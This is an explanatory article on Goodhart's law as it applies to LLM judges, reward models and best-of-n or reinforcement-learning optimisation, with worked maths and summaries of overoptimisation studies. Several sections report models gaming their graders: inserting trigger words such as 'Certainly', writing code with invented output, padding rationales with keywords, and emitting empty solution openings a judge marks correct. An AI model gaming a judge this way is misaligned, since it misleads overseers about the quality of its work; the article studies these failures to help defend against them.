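# Goodhart's law in subjective tasks: what happens when essays, answers and organisations are optimised to please a judge

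## Judges, scores and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or machines work to raise it. Economists and social scientists first described it in statistics such as the money supply and the crime rate, but it also applies to opinions. Much work has no test that can settle its quality. A computer can check a proof, but someone has to read an essay, form an opinion of it and turn that opinion into a mark. The reader, the writer or both may now be language models.

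Suppose someone has a language model write a thousand versions of an essay on the causes of the First World War, has a second model mark each out of ten, and keeps only the version with the highest mark. The target is what they want, a sound essay with accurate facts and a coherent argument. The procedure selects only for the mark, which is the proxy, a score that stands in for the target because nobody can measure the target directly. A judge is a person or a model whose opinion sets the score. The second model is a learned judge, trained or prompted to reproduce the evaluations that people would give.

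Some of the thousand essays will score well because they argue well, and others because they are long, sound confident, or use phrases the judge happens to favour. Appeal is anything that raises a judge's score, whether or not it makes the essay better. Appeal-seeking is a change in the work that raises its appeal without a matching gain in quality. The winning essay probably has a good deal of both quality and empty appeal, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone how much each contributed.

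### From the money supply to the exam mark

The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who spent many years at the Bank of England. He recounts its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short entry on a central banking blog. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target the quantity of money in the economy. Each country chose the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom would have disturbed any such relationship, but the breakdowns looked worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed a "law" that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. He wrote that this was a "humorous,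 throwaway line" based on limited observation, and that he never expected people to use it seriously.

A regularity can be real and still fail in this way. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying.

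The wording that most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on the audit of British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*. Her example was exam results. The more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less anyone can learn about a particular student from that degree.

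This version is much broader than Goodhart's remark about money, and vaguer. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, made it more precise by saying that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. This need not happen to every proxy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of the theory of deep learning, describes the law as a useful warning and not a theorem. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a counterexample. A judge who gives every essay one mark too many still ranks the essays correctly, so picking the top-scoring essay does no harm. Errors matter when they favour some essays over others.

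The American social psychologist Donald Campbell independently reached much the same conclusion, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits him with reaching it first. Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, stated two "pessimistic laws" about social indicators: the more a society uses a number to make decisions, (1) the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and (2) the more the number will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second law goes further than Goodhart's because it concerns damage to the work as well as to the measure.

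Campbell admitted that most of the evidence was anecdotal. Some American police departments were under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes that they solved. They could raise it by leaving complaints unrecorded until the crimes were solved, or by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of old burglaries, including, the researcher Jerome Skolnick suspected, some that he had not committed. In Texarkana, private contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains on a test taught the answers to its questions. Campbell thought that such tests may well be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but that they lose this value when a good score becomes the aim of the teaching.

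Campbell also compared elections with the census in Chicago. Elections there had elaborate precautions against fraud and the census had very few, yet people trusted the census and suspected the vote. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power. Until recently, hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions, so hardly anyone had a reason to tamper with it.

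### How a model becomes a judge

Goodhart and Campbell wrote about counts. An opinion recorded as a score becomes the same kind of measure, and a model trained to judge can produce millions of these scores.

One way to build a learned judge is to fit it to people's choices. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey the standard method. Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developers then train a model to attach a number, r, to any answer, so that the numbers predict the picks. The link between numbers and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired contests:

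P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two answers have the same score, the formula gives each an even chance of being chosen. If one answer is ahead by one point, the formula predicts that raters will choose it about 73% of the time, and if it is ahead by two, about 88%. Training adjusts the model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The trained model is called a reward model, a learned judge whose scores can be used to train another model or select among its outputs.

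This procedure uses only the raters' picks, not their reasons. If raters tended to pick the longer answer, length helps to predict their choices and the model may learn to reward it, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out. The fit is the same whether the raters liked length itself or the extra information that usually came with it.

The other, quicker way is to give a general-purpose language model instructions, and often a rubric (a written list of weighted criteria), and ask it to grade. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene, cites the most influential evidence for this practice, a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that strong models agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat. Human raters agree with one another about as often, according to *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy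 through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026). Agreement between models and humans varies with the task and with the human raters' expertise, but many developers choose a prompted judge because it is much cheaper and faster than a panel of readers.

Developers also combine the two. Some train a model specifically for grading, and some use a prompted judge instead of human raters to make the choices that a reward model is trained on. Wang and colleagues observe that, in the second case, training maximises a simplified copy of another model's approximation of what people value.

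### Three ways to push on a score

A judge who only observes does little damage. Problems start when a process selects for high scores, and how hard it selects is called optimisation pressure.

The thousand essays are an example of best-of-n, which means producing n candidates and keeping the one the judge scores highest. The writing model doesn't change, so every essay is one it could already have written. A larger n applies more optimisation pressure, because a wider search is more likely to find the rare essay that scores well because of a weakness in the judge.

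In reinforcement learning, the model produces text, the judge scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of text more likely. This cycle repeats many times, usually with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. A habit that once appeared in one essay in ten thousand can become the model's normal way of writing.

When the writer is a person, tying the score to a grade, salary or budget has the same effect, because people adjust their work to raise the score. Nearly all of Campbell's examples involve such incentives. The clearest comes from Soviet industry, where nail factories made the largest nails when their official goal was total weight and the smallest when it was the number of items.

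This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. In the essay example, the writing model has no information about the judge, and the bias towards the judge's tastes comes from the choice of the winner. Wahi makes the general point that an optimiser need not represent the evaluator's weakness, because keeping whatever scores well is enough to concentrate the output on that weakness. A student who writes longer answers after noticing that they get better marks may sincerely believe that longer answers are better. The Texarkana contractors, however, knew what they were doing. Wang and colleagues write of models that "pander" to a judge, and some models may do so, but the paper's basic account requires only an imperfect score and a strong search.

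*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case somewhere in between. An automatic optimiser was revising the prompt of a system that identified defects and gave a rationale for each finding. The judge that graded the rationales gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser rewrote the prompt to make every rationale begin with a fixed preamble full of them, which broke no rule. Wahi reports that the share of rationales that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the precision with which the system identified defects did not change.

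### Two gaps between the score and the quality

A learned judge can go wrong in two places, and it helps to write them as a sum:

score − quality = (score − what people would say) + (what people would say − quality)

Suppose a judge gives an essay nine out of ten, the raters it imitates would have given it seven, and the essay deserves five. Two of the four extra points come from the judge imitating the raters badly, and the other two come from the raters overrating the essay.

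The gap between the judge and the people exists because training against a learned judge maximises "a model of human judgement rather than the judgement itself" (*The Veto Variable*, 2026). This gap can be wide even when a trial suggests it is narrow. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers tuned a judge on 15 directories until it exactly matched human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 repositories it matched them only 51.9% of the time.

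Even an LLM judge that imitated human raters perfectly would not measure quality perfectly, because raters get tired, skim, disagree with one another and often lack the knowledge to spot a mistake. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) concludes that judges trained on human evaluations inevitably inherit their biases and inconsistencies. For this reason, *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) treats agreement with human labels as "a noisy target rather than as ground truth".

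Most published figures on learned judges, including the 80% on general chat, measure agreement with people. They cover only the first bracket of the sum, the gap between the judge and human raters, and not the second, the gap between those raters' verdicts and actual quality. A judge that agreed with hurried raters 100% of the time would reward padding as much as they do.

### Two meanings of "subjective"

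People call a task subjective for two reasons. Sometimes its quality is partly a matter of taste. Fiction is the usual example, and *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on training models to tell stories, gives the usual reason, which is that there is no correct answer to compare a story with. At other times quality is a matter of fact, but checking it is slow or expensive, so people rely on an impression. For example, whether medical advice will help a patient is a matter of fact, but someone rating the advice today has to go by how it reads.

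Raters can be mistaken about a question of fact. It is odd to tell people they are wrong about what they like, but their ratings can still fail to match what readers will enjoy. A rater who compares two openings in a minute may prefer the one that would bore them by the third chapter, and paid raters may not share the tastes of the people who buy the book.

An essay has both kinds of quality. Its style is largely a matter of taste, but the accuracy of its dates and quotations and the soundness of its reasoning are not. The designer could list everything that "good" includes and have the judge score each item. This would help with the dates, but if the list includes "the argument is sound", someone must still decide whether it is, and that decision is another opinion.

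The performance of an organisation belongs mostly to the second kind. A job-training programme either raised its clients' earnings or did not, but Campbell opens by remarking that often nobody can tell whether a social project had any effect, because much else was changing at the same time and many other projects could have moved the same figures. A good answer may take years and a control group. An official who must decide soon whether to renew the programme's budget has neither, and will read its annual report instead.

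## How selection separates the score from the quality

Even if the judge of the thousand essays didn't favour certain phrases or longer essays, and overrated or underrated essays only by chance, the top-scoring essay would still be worse than its score suggests. A short calculation shows how much worse.

### Loss without reversal

An essay's score can be written as S = Q + E, where Q is its quality and E is the judge's error. Both are measured from their averages, so an average essay has Q = 0 and the errors average 0. We assume that Q and E each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and are independent, so an essay's quality doesn't help predict the judge's error on it. If an essay gets a high score S, how much of that score is quality?

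If Q and E vary equally, symmetry gives the answer. The two are interchangeable, so on average each accounts for half of the score. If they vary unequally, look for the fraction b that makes the remainder, Q − bS, uncorrelated with S. The covariance of this remainder with S is var(Q) − b(var(Q) + var(E)), which is zero when b = var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E)). For normal variables like these, uncorrelated means independent, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score. Therefore:

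expected Q, given S = S · var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E))

Suppose quality and the judge's error each have a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning essay scores about 4.6. Half of that, about 2.3, is quality. A judge who could see quality directly would pick an essay with a quality of about 3.2, and a judge with an error variance of a quarter would pick one with a quality of about 2.9.

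Choosing from more essays raises both the expected quality of the top-scoring one and the amount by which its score is expected to overstate that quality. Both figures are about 1.1 for ten essays and 2.3 for a thousand. Expected quality never falls as n grows, because it is always the same positive fraction of the score. If this were the only problem, it would still make sense to choose the top-scoring essay and discount its mark.

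### Three answers and a reversal

Quality can also fall while the score rises. The economist Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with only three possible answers to a question:

| Answer | How often the model writes it | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, that C has a lot of. The judge looks excellent on the model's ordinary output because it ranks A above B, C rarely appears, and the correlation between score and quality is about 0.88.

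Under best-of-n, C wins whenever it appears among the n candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. B wins only if all n candidates are B, which happens with probability 0.49ⁿ. Otherwise A wins.

| n | Chance that C wins | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.627 | 0.734 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

A little selection helps because it removes B, and quality peaks at n = 4. After that the search mostly finds more of C, and from n = 19 the chosen answer is on average worse than one picked at random. The average score keeps rising throughout. The stage after n = 4, where the proxy still rises while the target falls, is called overoptimisation.

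C scores just 0.02 higher than A, but best-of-n depends only on the ranking, so a small advantage does as much harm as a large one. Gans worked the example out for reinforcement learning, where training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(score/λ) and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. As the penalty weakens, average quality again rises and then falls. It peaks at about 0.86 and drops towards 0.4 as the model learns to write C every time.

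The errors in the thousand essays' scores were unrelated to quality, but here the judge overrates the worst answer most.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into four kinds, building on an earlier list by Garrabrant.

A *regressional* effect occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raised the score. The example of the thousand essays with random errors shows this effect alone. The effect occurs with every inexact measure, but it is the mildest of the four because the top-scoring essay is still the most likely to be the best.

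An *extremal* effect occurs when selection reaches work so unusual that the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Among school essays of 300 to 900 words, the longer ones may well be better, because they contain more evidence. A judge fitted to such essays learns to reward length, so someone who searches hard for high scores will find 5,000-word essays full of repetition. The judge may have learned a rule that was only roughly right even for ordinary essays, or the relationship between length and quality may change beyond some length. Answer C is another example, because it was too rare to spoil the correlation until selection made it common.

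A *causal* effect occurs when someone changes a feature that accompanies quality but does not produce it. Well-read students cite more sources and also write better essays, so citations predict quality. A teacher could therefore pick good essays reasonably well from a pile already written by choosing those that cite the most sources. But if the teacher demands ten citations, students will add them without reading more, and the number of citations will no longer predict quality.

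An *adversarial* effect requires another party with its own aims. For example, a tutoring company finds out which phrases raise the grading model's scores and sells students a template full of them. Often the person who sets the measure creates the adversary by rewarding high scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

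Several of these effects can act on one essay at once. An essay may win because it is padded, because the marker made an error in its favour and because the writer bought a template, and it is impossible to tell from the mark which mattered most.

### When a few errors are enormous

Even errors unrelated to quality can cancel the whole benefit of selection if very large ones are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a result of this kind for heavy-tailed errors, whose probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential as their size increases. Financial returns are a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution, while the normal distribution has light tails.

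Suppose an essay scores 6 points above average. If quality and error are both normal with variance 1, the essay is about 8,000 times as likely to have 3 points of quality and 3 of error as to have no quality and 6 points of error, because under a normal distribution two moderately rare events are far more probable than one very rare one. If both instead have a heavy tail, with probability density proportional to e^(−√|x|), no quality and 6 points of error becomes nearly three times as likely as 3 points of each. If the error has a much heavier tail than the quality, an extreme score almost always comes from a single huge error.

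Kwa and colleagues show that in this last case, as the threshold for selection rises, the expected quality of the selected work returns to the average for unselected work. The word "catastrophic" in the paper's title overstates this result, since selection ends up no worse than not selecting. If the error instead has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound.

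Heavy tails also defeat the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, the penalty for straying from the original model. The penalty is normally proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(new ‖ old) = sum over all texts x of P_new(x) · log(P_new(x) / P_old(x))

The divergence is zero if the model has not changed. If the model now always writes an answer that it used to write one time in a hundred, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. But making a rare text much more likely adds little to the divergence if the text is still rare. If one text in a million receives a mistaken score of 10,000, a model that learns to write such a text once in a thousand attempts, and otherwise stays the same, raises its average score by about 10 and increases the divergence by only about 0.006.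 The penalty therefore hardly changes, and the other 999 answers in a thousand are no better than before.

Real judges may not make such errors. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models, then searched for strings of words with very high rewards. The rewards looked light-tailed. Using the best string in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of more than 13 units and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and later reward models may behave differently.

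The more serious objection is that the reassuring results about light tails, unlike the KL loophole, require the judge's errors to be independent of quality, which is hard to believe of an actual judge. A grader that overrates confident prose will make its largest errors on essays that are confident but otherwise weak. Kwa and colleagues accept that the assumption seems false in practice and give a counterexample in which the guarantee fails without it. Their judge scores very good and very bad essays exactly right and makes errors only on those within one standard deviation of the average. The errors are normally distributed and, for essays of any given quality, average zero. The highest scores nevertheless go almost entirely to middling essays with lucky errors, and selection works worse than it would if the judge were less accurate about the best essays. However hard one selects, expected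 quality never gets more than one standard deviation above the average.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that quality and error are independent. If both are normal with covariance c, the fraction of a high score that is quality becomes (var(Q) + c) / (var(Q) + var(E) + 2c). This is always positive when quality varies more than error does, so selecting for higher scores still raises expected quality. In a different construction, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when quality is lowest, and selection drives quality to its minimum. A lighter tail makes quality fall faster in this construction, the reverse of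 what the independent case would suggest. How errors relate to quality can therefore matter as much as their size, and that relationship cannot be derived from mathematics alone for a particular judge.

### A measurement with an artificial "gold" judge

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the foundational measurements. Having people rate the answers at every stage would have taken a vast number of ratings, so the researchers, then at OpenAI, used a model instead. They made a reward model with 6 billion parameters the "gold" judge and defined true quality as its score. They had it choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices. Finally, they optimised a language model against one of the smaller reward models and tracked the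 gold score throughout.

The gold score rose and later fell, while the small judge's score kept rising. Two formulas described the gold score well, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the early gains come, and β sets how fast overoptimisation reduces them. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). The curve for reinforcement learning bends down more gradually because the logarithm in its formula grows more slowly than d. In best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand candidates and 10 for sixty thousand.

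Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, but the researchers found that the alternatives fitted worse.

If random, independent errors had been the only problem, the gold score would have kept rising, as it did with the thousand essays. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall mainly to extremal effects, in which the writing model drifts towards kinds of answers the small judge was never trained on. They thought the models of the time were too weak for adversarial effects.

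Bigger judges were harder to exploit. As the small judge grew, α and β changed smoothly enough that the researchers could predict the peak gold score from the judge's size. More data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons, but below that, judges of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times brought no improvement.

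A writing model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty acted much like stopping the training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

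KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimisation pressure across methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. When the researchers instead plotted the gold score against the small judge's score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, one of the small judges scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. The judge's top answer among thirty was a sentence about stirring liquid, with a gold score of −0.15, and its top answer among a hundred described a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. The small judge's own scores for these three answers rose from 0.23 to 0.65 to 0.90. Results for single questions are erratic, and the clean curves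 appear only when the scores are averaged over many questions.

With 30,000 candidates, the winning answer was a pothole, "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold judge gave it 0.55, more than it gave the sponge. Most people would surely disagree, but a synthetic gold judge's scores don't reflect that. The experiment treats the gold judge's score as actual quality, so it measures only one of the two gaps between score and quality, the one between a learned judge and the judge it imitates. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and add that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to carry over to people. Answers that exploit a weakness shared by both judges would score higher with both and look like progress, so quality may well peak before the gold score does.

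The fall still needs explaining, because Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed rewards in the open reward models they tested and proved that light-tailed, independent errors do not cause a fall. They prefer the explanation that the errors are not independent, because the features that earn an undeserved reward also tend to make an answer worse, as irrelevant detail does. They allow that OpenAI's reward models might instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

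Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the writing model on raters' choices without fitting a reward model first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as a reference judge, a stronger or independent judge that plays no part in the optimisation. The trained model's win rate followed the same formula as in reinforcement learning, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that padding was only one of several ways to win.

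### How much the raters' choices can buy

A developer can stop before the peak, or collect fresh comparisons and retrain the judge. Gao and colleagues calculated how much retraining might help. If the developer covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new judge for each, the formula for reinforcement learning gives an extra gold score of βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and the researchers tested neither assumption. Because the gain is logarithmic, going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty.

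A more general theory arrived in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much true reward anyone can gain from M comparisons while keeping the KL divergence within a budget K. In their model the rewards of possible answers are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given question. The gain over the original model then cannot exceed

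σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

whatever method the developer uses. Each half of the bound has a simple reason. A model that stays close to its starting point cannot concentrate much on the best answers, and this limits the gain to σ√(2K). The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this model, reveal nothing about any others. The developer can do no better than find the best of those 2M, and the best of many normal draws grows only as the square root of a logarithm. The same slow growth explains why the best of a thousand essays was only about twice as good as the best of ten.

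More data therefore helps only a little. If every answer is relevant (p = 1), the data limit is about 3.9σ with a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ with a million. In theory, the optimisation budget K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the raters' information unused, and a larger one selects for differences that the data contain no information about. The theorem only sets a ceiling, where quality would level off if the judge used its data perfectly. Whether quality then falls depends on the particular judge's mistakes.

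Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction about data with a larger version of the 2022 experiment. A reward model with 70 billion parameters acted as the gold judge, and smaller judges, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, learned from M of its choices, where M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each smaller judge, they found the peak gold score over searches of up to 8,192 candidates. For the smallest judge, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The result held when they added enough noise to the gold judge's choices to reverse about a third of the labels.

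These figures rule out rapid growth much more firmly than they establish the exact formula. In the same test, log M accounted for 99.0%. It fit slightly better than √(log M) when the smallest judge learned from noisy choices, but √(log M) fit better for the larger judges when the labels were clean. The rewards of actual answers were lopsided and not quite normally distributed, so the pattern seems to hold somewhat beyond the proof's assumptions. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human raters or with a writing model that they train. They reweighted a fixed pool of answers instead of using reinforcement learning, so the pool could not include any answer that the original model never wrote.

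## Why a judge is usually easier to game than a test

Developers can also train a model against a verifiable test, which checks work by a fixed procedure instead of by opinion. Examples include running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones, or checking a formal proof line by line. A test result is still a proxy, because a program can pass every test and fail on an untested input. The usual argument that judges are easier to game has four premises: (1) judges see the work but not its consequences, (2) they rely on cues that take little effort to produce, (3) their errors are systematic, and (4) the facts that would expose an error arrive late or never.

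### Reading the work instead of using it

The judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* graded software by reading it. One program kept allocating memory in a busy loop without releasing it, so under sustained load it would run out of memory and crash. The judge called the code idiomatic and gave it four out of five for robustness, while a human expert gave it one. A long enough test under load would have exposed the fault without relying on anyone's opinion.

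The expert probably found the fault by reading too, so a judge who knows enough can often work out the consequences that way. A one-second test would have missed the fault. Tests are better than judges here only if they reproduce the conditions in which the work will fail.

### Cues that cost less than quality

A judge who lacks time or knowledge relies on cues such as length, fluency and a confident tone, several of which also raise the marks of exam essays. These cues are ordinarily useful, because people who understand a subject usually write about it more fluently. But a language model can write fluently about almost anything, so its fluency is much weaker evidence that it is right.

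A judge can overrate answers even when nobody is trying to fool it. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had a small commercial model write solutions to Python problems and grade them without running them. They then ran the problems' own tests. From 32 honest attempts at each problem, they picked the one the judge overrated most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's marks for these attempts were on average 0.53 higher than the test results. The researchers also told a model to write subtly wrong code that would fool the judge, but most of its code was correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judge could resist deliberate deception.

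Instructions change how easily a judge accepts such work, though not always usefully. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), judges chose the best of 16 programs. Changing one word of the instructions, from strict to lenient, moved a Llama judge from accepting too little (a gap of −0.11 between its verdicts and the unit tests) to accepting far too much (+0.72). A larger judge from another family had a gap of 0.38, compared with 0.59 for a smaller one.

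### Errors that an optimiser can repeat

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

Suppose a checker makes random errors, accepting 20% of wrong answers and rejecting 20% of right ones. If an accepted answer scores 1 and a rejected one 0, right answers average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. The difference is 0.6 instead of 1, which slows learning, but right answers still score higher. Now suppose the checker accepts anything that contains the word "Certainly". A wrong answer with that word scores 1 every time, as much as a right one.

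In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a perfect checker to which they deliberately added errors. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final result. Wrongly rejecting a common answer format also caused only a delay, because the model learned to avoid that format. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model's accuracy improved and then stalled. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the model started writing code followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

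The share of wrong answers the checker accepted at the start did not predict which of these would happen. A developer who measures a judge's error rate before training therefore learns little about how well the judge will hold up. The outcome depends more on whether the model can easily find the trigger and whether using it interferes with the task.

### When the facts reach the judge

A judge's mistakes do less harm if the facts soon correct them. Programming is convenient for studying this because test results are available immediately and researchers can choose how many of them to show the judge. Reddy M and Karmakar trained four copies of a small language model on Python problems, changing only the source of the reward. They also ran the tests on every program the copies wrote, whatever the source of the reward.

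| Source of the reward | Best test score during training | Final test score |
|---|---|---|
| A learned judge, never updated | 0.617 | 0.063 |
| The same judge, updated with an LLM's opinions | 0.635 | 0.288 |
| The same judge, updated with test results | 0.665 | 0.397 |
| The tests themselves | 0.687 | 0.460 |

Every 25 steps, the updated judges received new labels for a tenth of the recent programs. The judge that was never updated gave higher and higher scores while the model's answers shrank to about 17 tokens (words or parts of words) of useless text. Each row is a single run, and even the model trained on the tests finished well below its best, so part of the decline must come from the training procedure. Still, updating the judge with test results for a tenth of the programs preserved most of the performance that training on the tests themselves would have preserved. Labels from an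 LLM for the same number of programs preserved less.

For advice, the nearest equivalent to a test is to ask people for a rating after they have acted on it. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that ratings given with hindsight generally bring a model closer to what people want. But hindsight takes time, so developers who want many ratings quickly will collect first impressions.

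### Running a program against reading it

Reddy M and Karmakar also compared a test and a learned judge directly, under best-of-n selection. They used a toy programming language with six operations: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate and square. Each of 60 tasks was to find a program that behaves like a hidden program of four operations, such as "add 1, double, square, subtract 1", which turns 2 into 35. A candidate's quality was the share of eight inputs for which it gave the right output.

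One selector ran every candidate program. The other was a learned judge, which was trained for each task on 1,000 random programs and their true scores. Its score was a weighted sum of only the program's length and the counts of its operations and adjacent pairs of operations, so a wide search favoured programs with a lot of the highly weighted features.

A program picked at random had an average quality of 0.079. When programs were selected by execution, quality rose steadily and reached 0.83 with 2,048 candidates. When the learned judge selected them, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, although the judge's score rose throughout. The curve has the same shape as the one Gao and colleagues measured with a model as the gold judge, but here the measure of quality is exact.

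The result is less general than it looks. Execution was certain to do better than the judge because the researchers defined quality as the result of execution, but most real tests cover only part of what people want from a program. The judge was also deliberately crude, too simple for anyone to use for grading real code.

The researchers then repeated the experiment in a richer language with about ten billion possible programs. Quality under the crude judge now levelled off instead of collapsing, at 0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096. Under a better judge, which used 359 features of each program, quality kept improving to 0.357, about 59% of what was achieved by running the programs. Actual language models did better still when they judged Python solutions without running them. With two candidates, the weaker model's choices were 84% as good as those made by running the tests,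 and with 32 they were 73% as good. For a stronger model the figure fell from 86% to 82%, which may be chance.

Even when a weak judge doesn't collapse, it needs many more candidates than a perfect judge to find equally good work. If quality and score follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.5, the weak judge needs nearly 600 candidates to find one as good as a perfect judge would find among ten. The crude judge had about that correlation in the richer language, but it did worse than this calculation implies because its errors were not just random.

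### A known answer does not make a test

Even when a mathematics problem has a single correct answer, that answer can take many forms, such as 90° and 0.5π, so some developers give a language model the correct answer and ask it whether a reply matches. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report discovering a weakness in this method when one of their training runs collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and was writing only a few words that would normally introduce a solution, which the judge kept marking correct.

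They then gave a range of judges replies with no content, some just a single punctuation mark. Averaged over five sets of questions, OpenAI's o1 accepted 6% of these replies and an open model with 70 billion parameters accepted 81%. The researchers retrained a small judge on 20,000 extra examples of empty openings marked as wrong, and its acceptance rate fell to about 0.1%, including on empty replies it had not seen in training. This fault can therefore be fixed once someone knows about it. The judges are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may not share it. The study does show that a task with a known answer becomes gameable when a model judges whether the answer matches.

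The alternative to a learned judge is a set of fixed rules for comparing answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that more than 99% of the answers such rules accepted were correct, but that the rules also rejected about 14% of correct answers. A learned judge can therefore be a useful addition to a test. Asking an ordinary language model for a second opinion on the rejected answers raised the trained model's average result on mathematics exams from 55.0 to 57.3.

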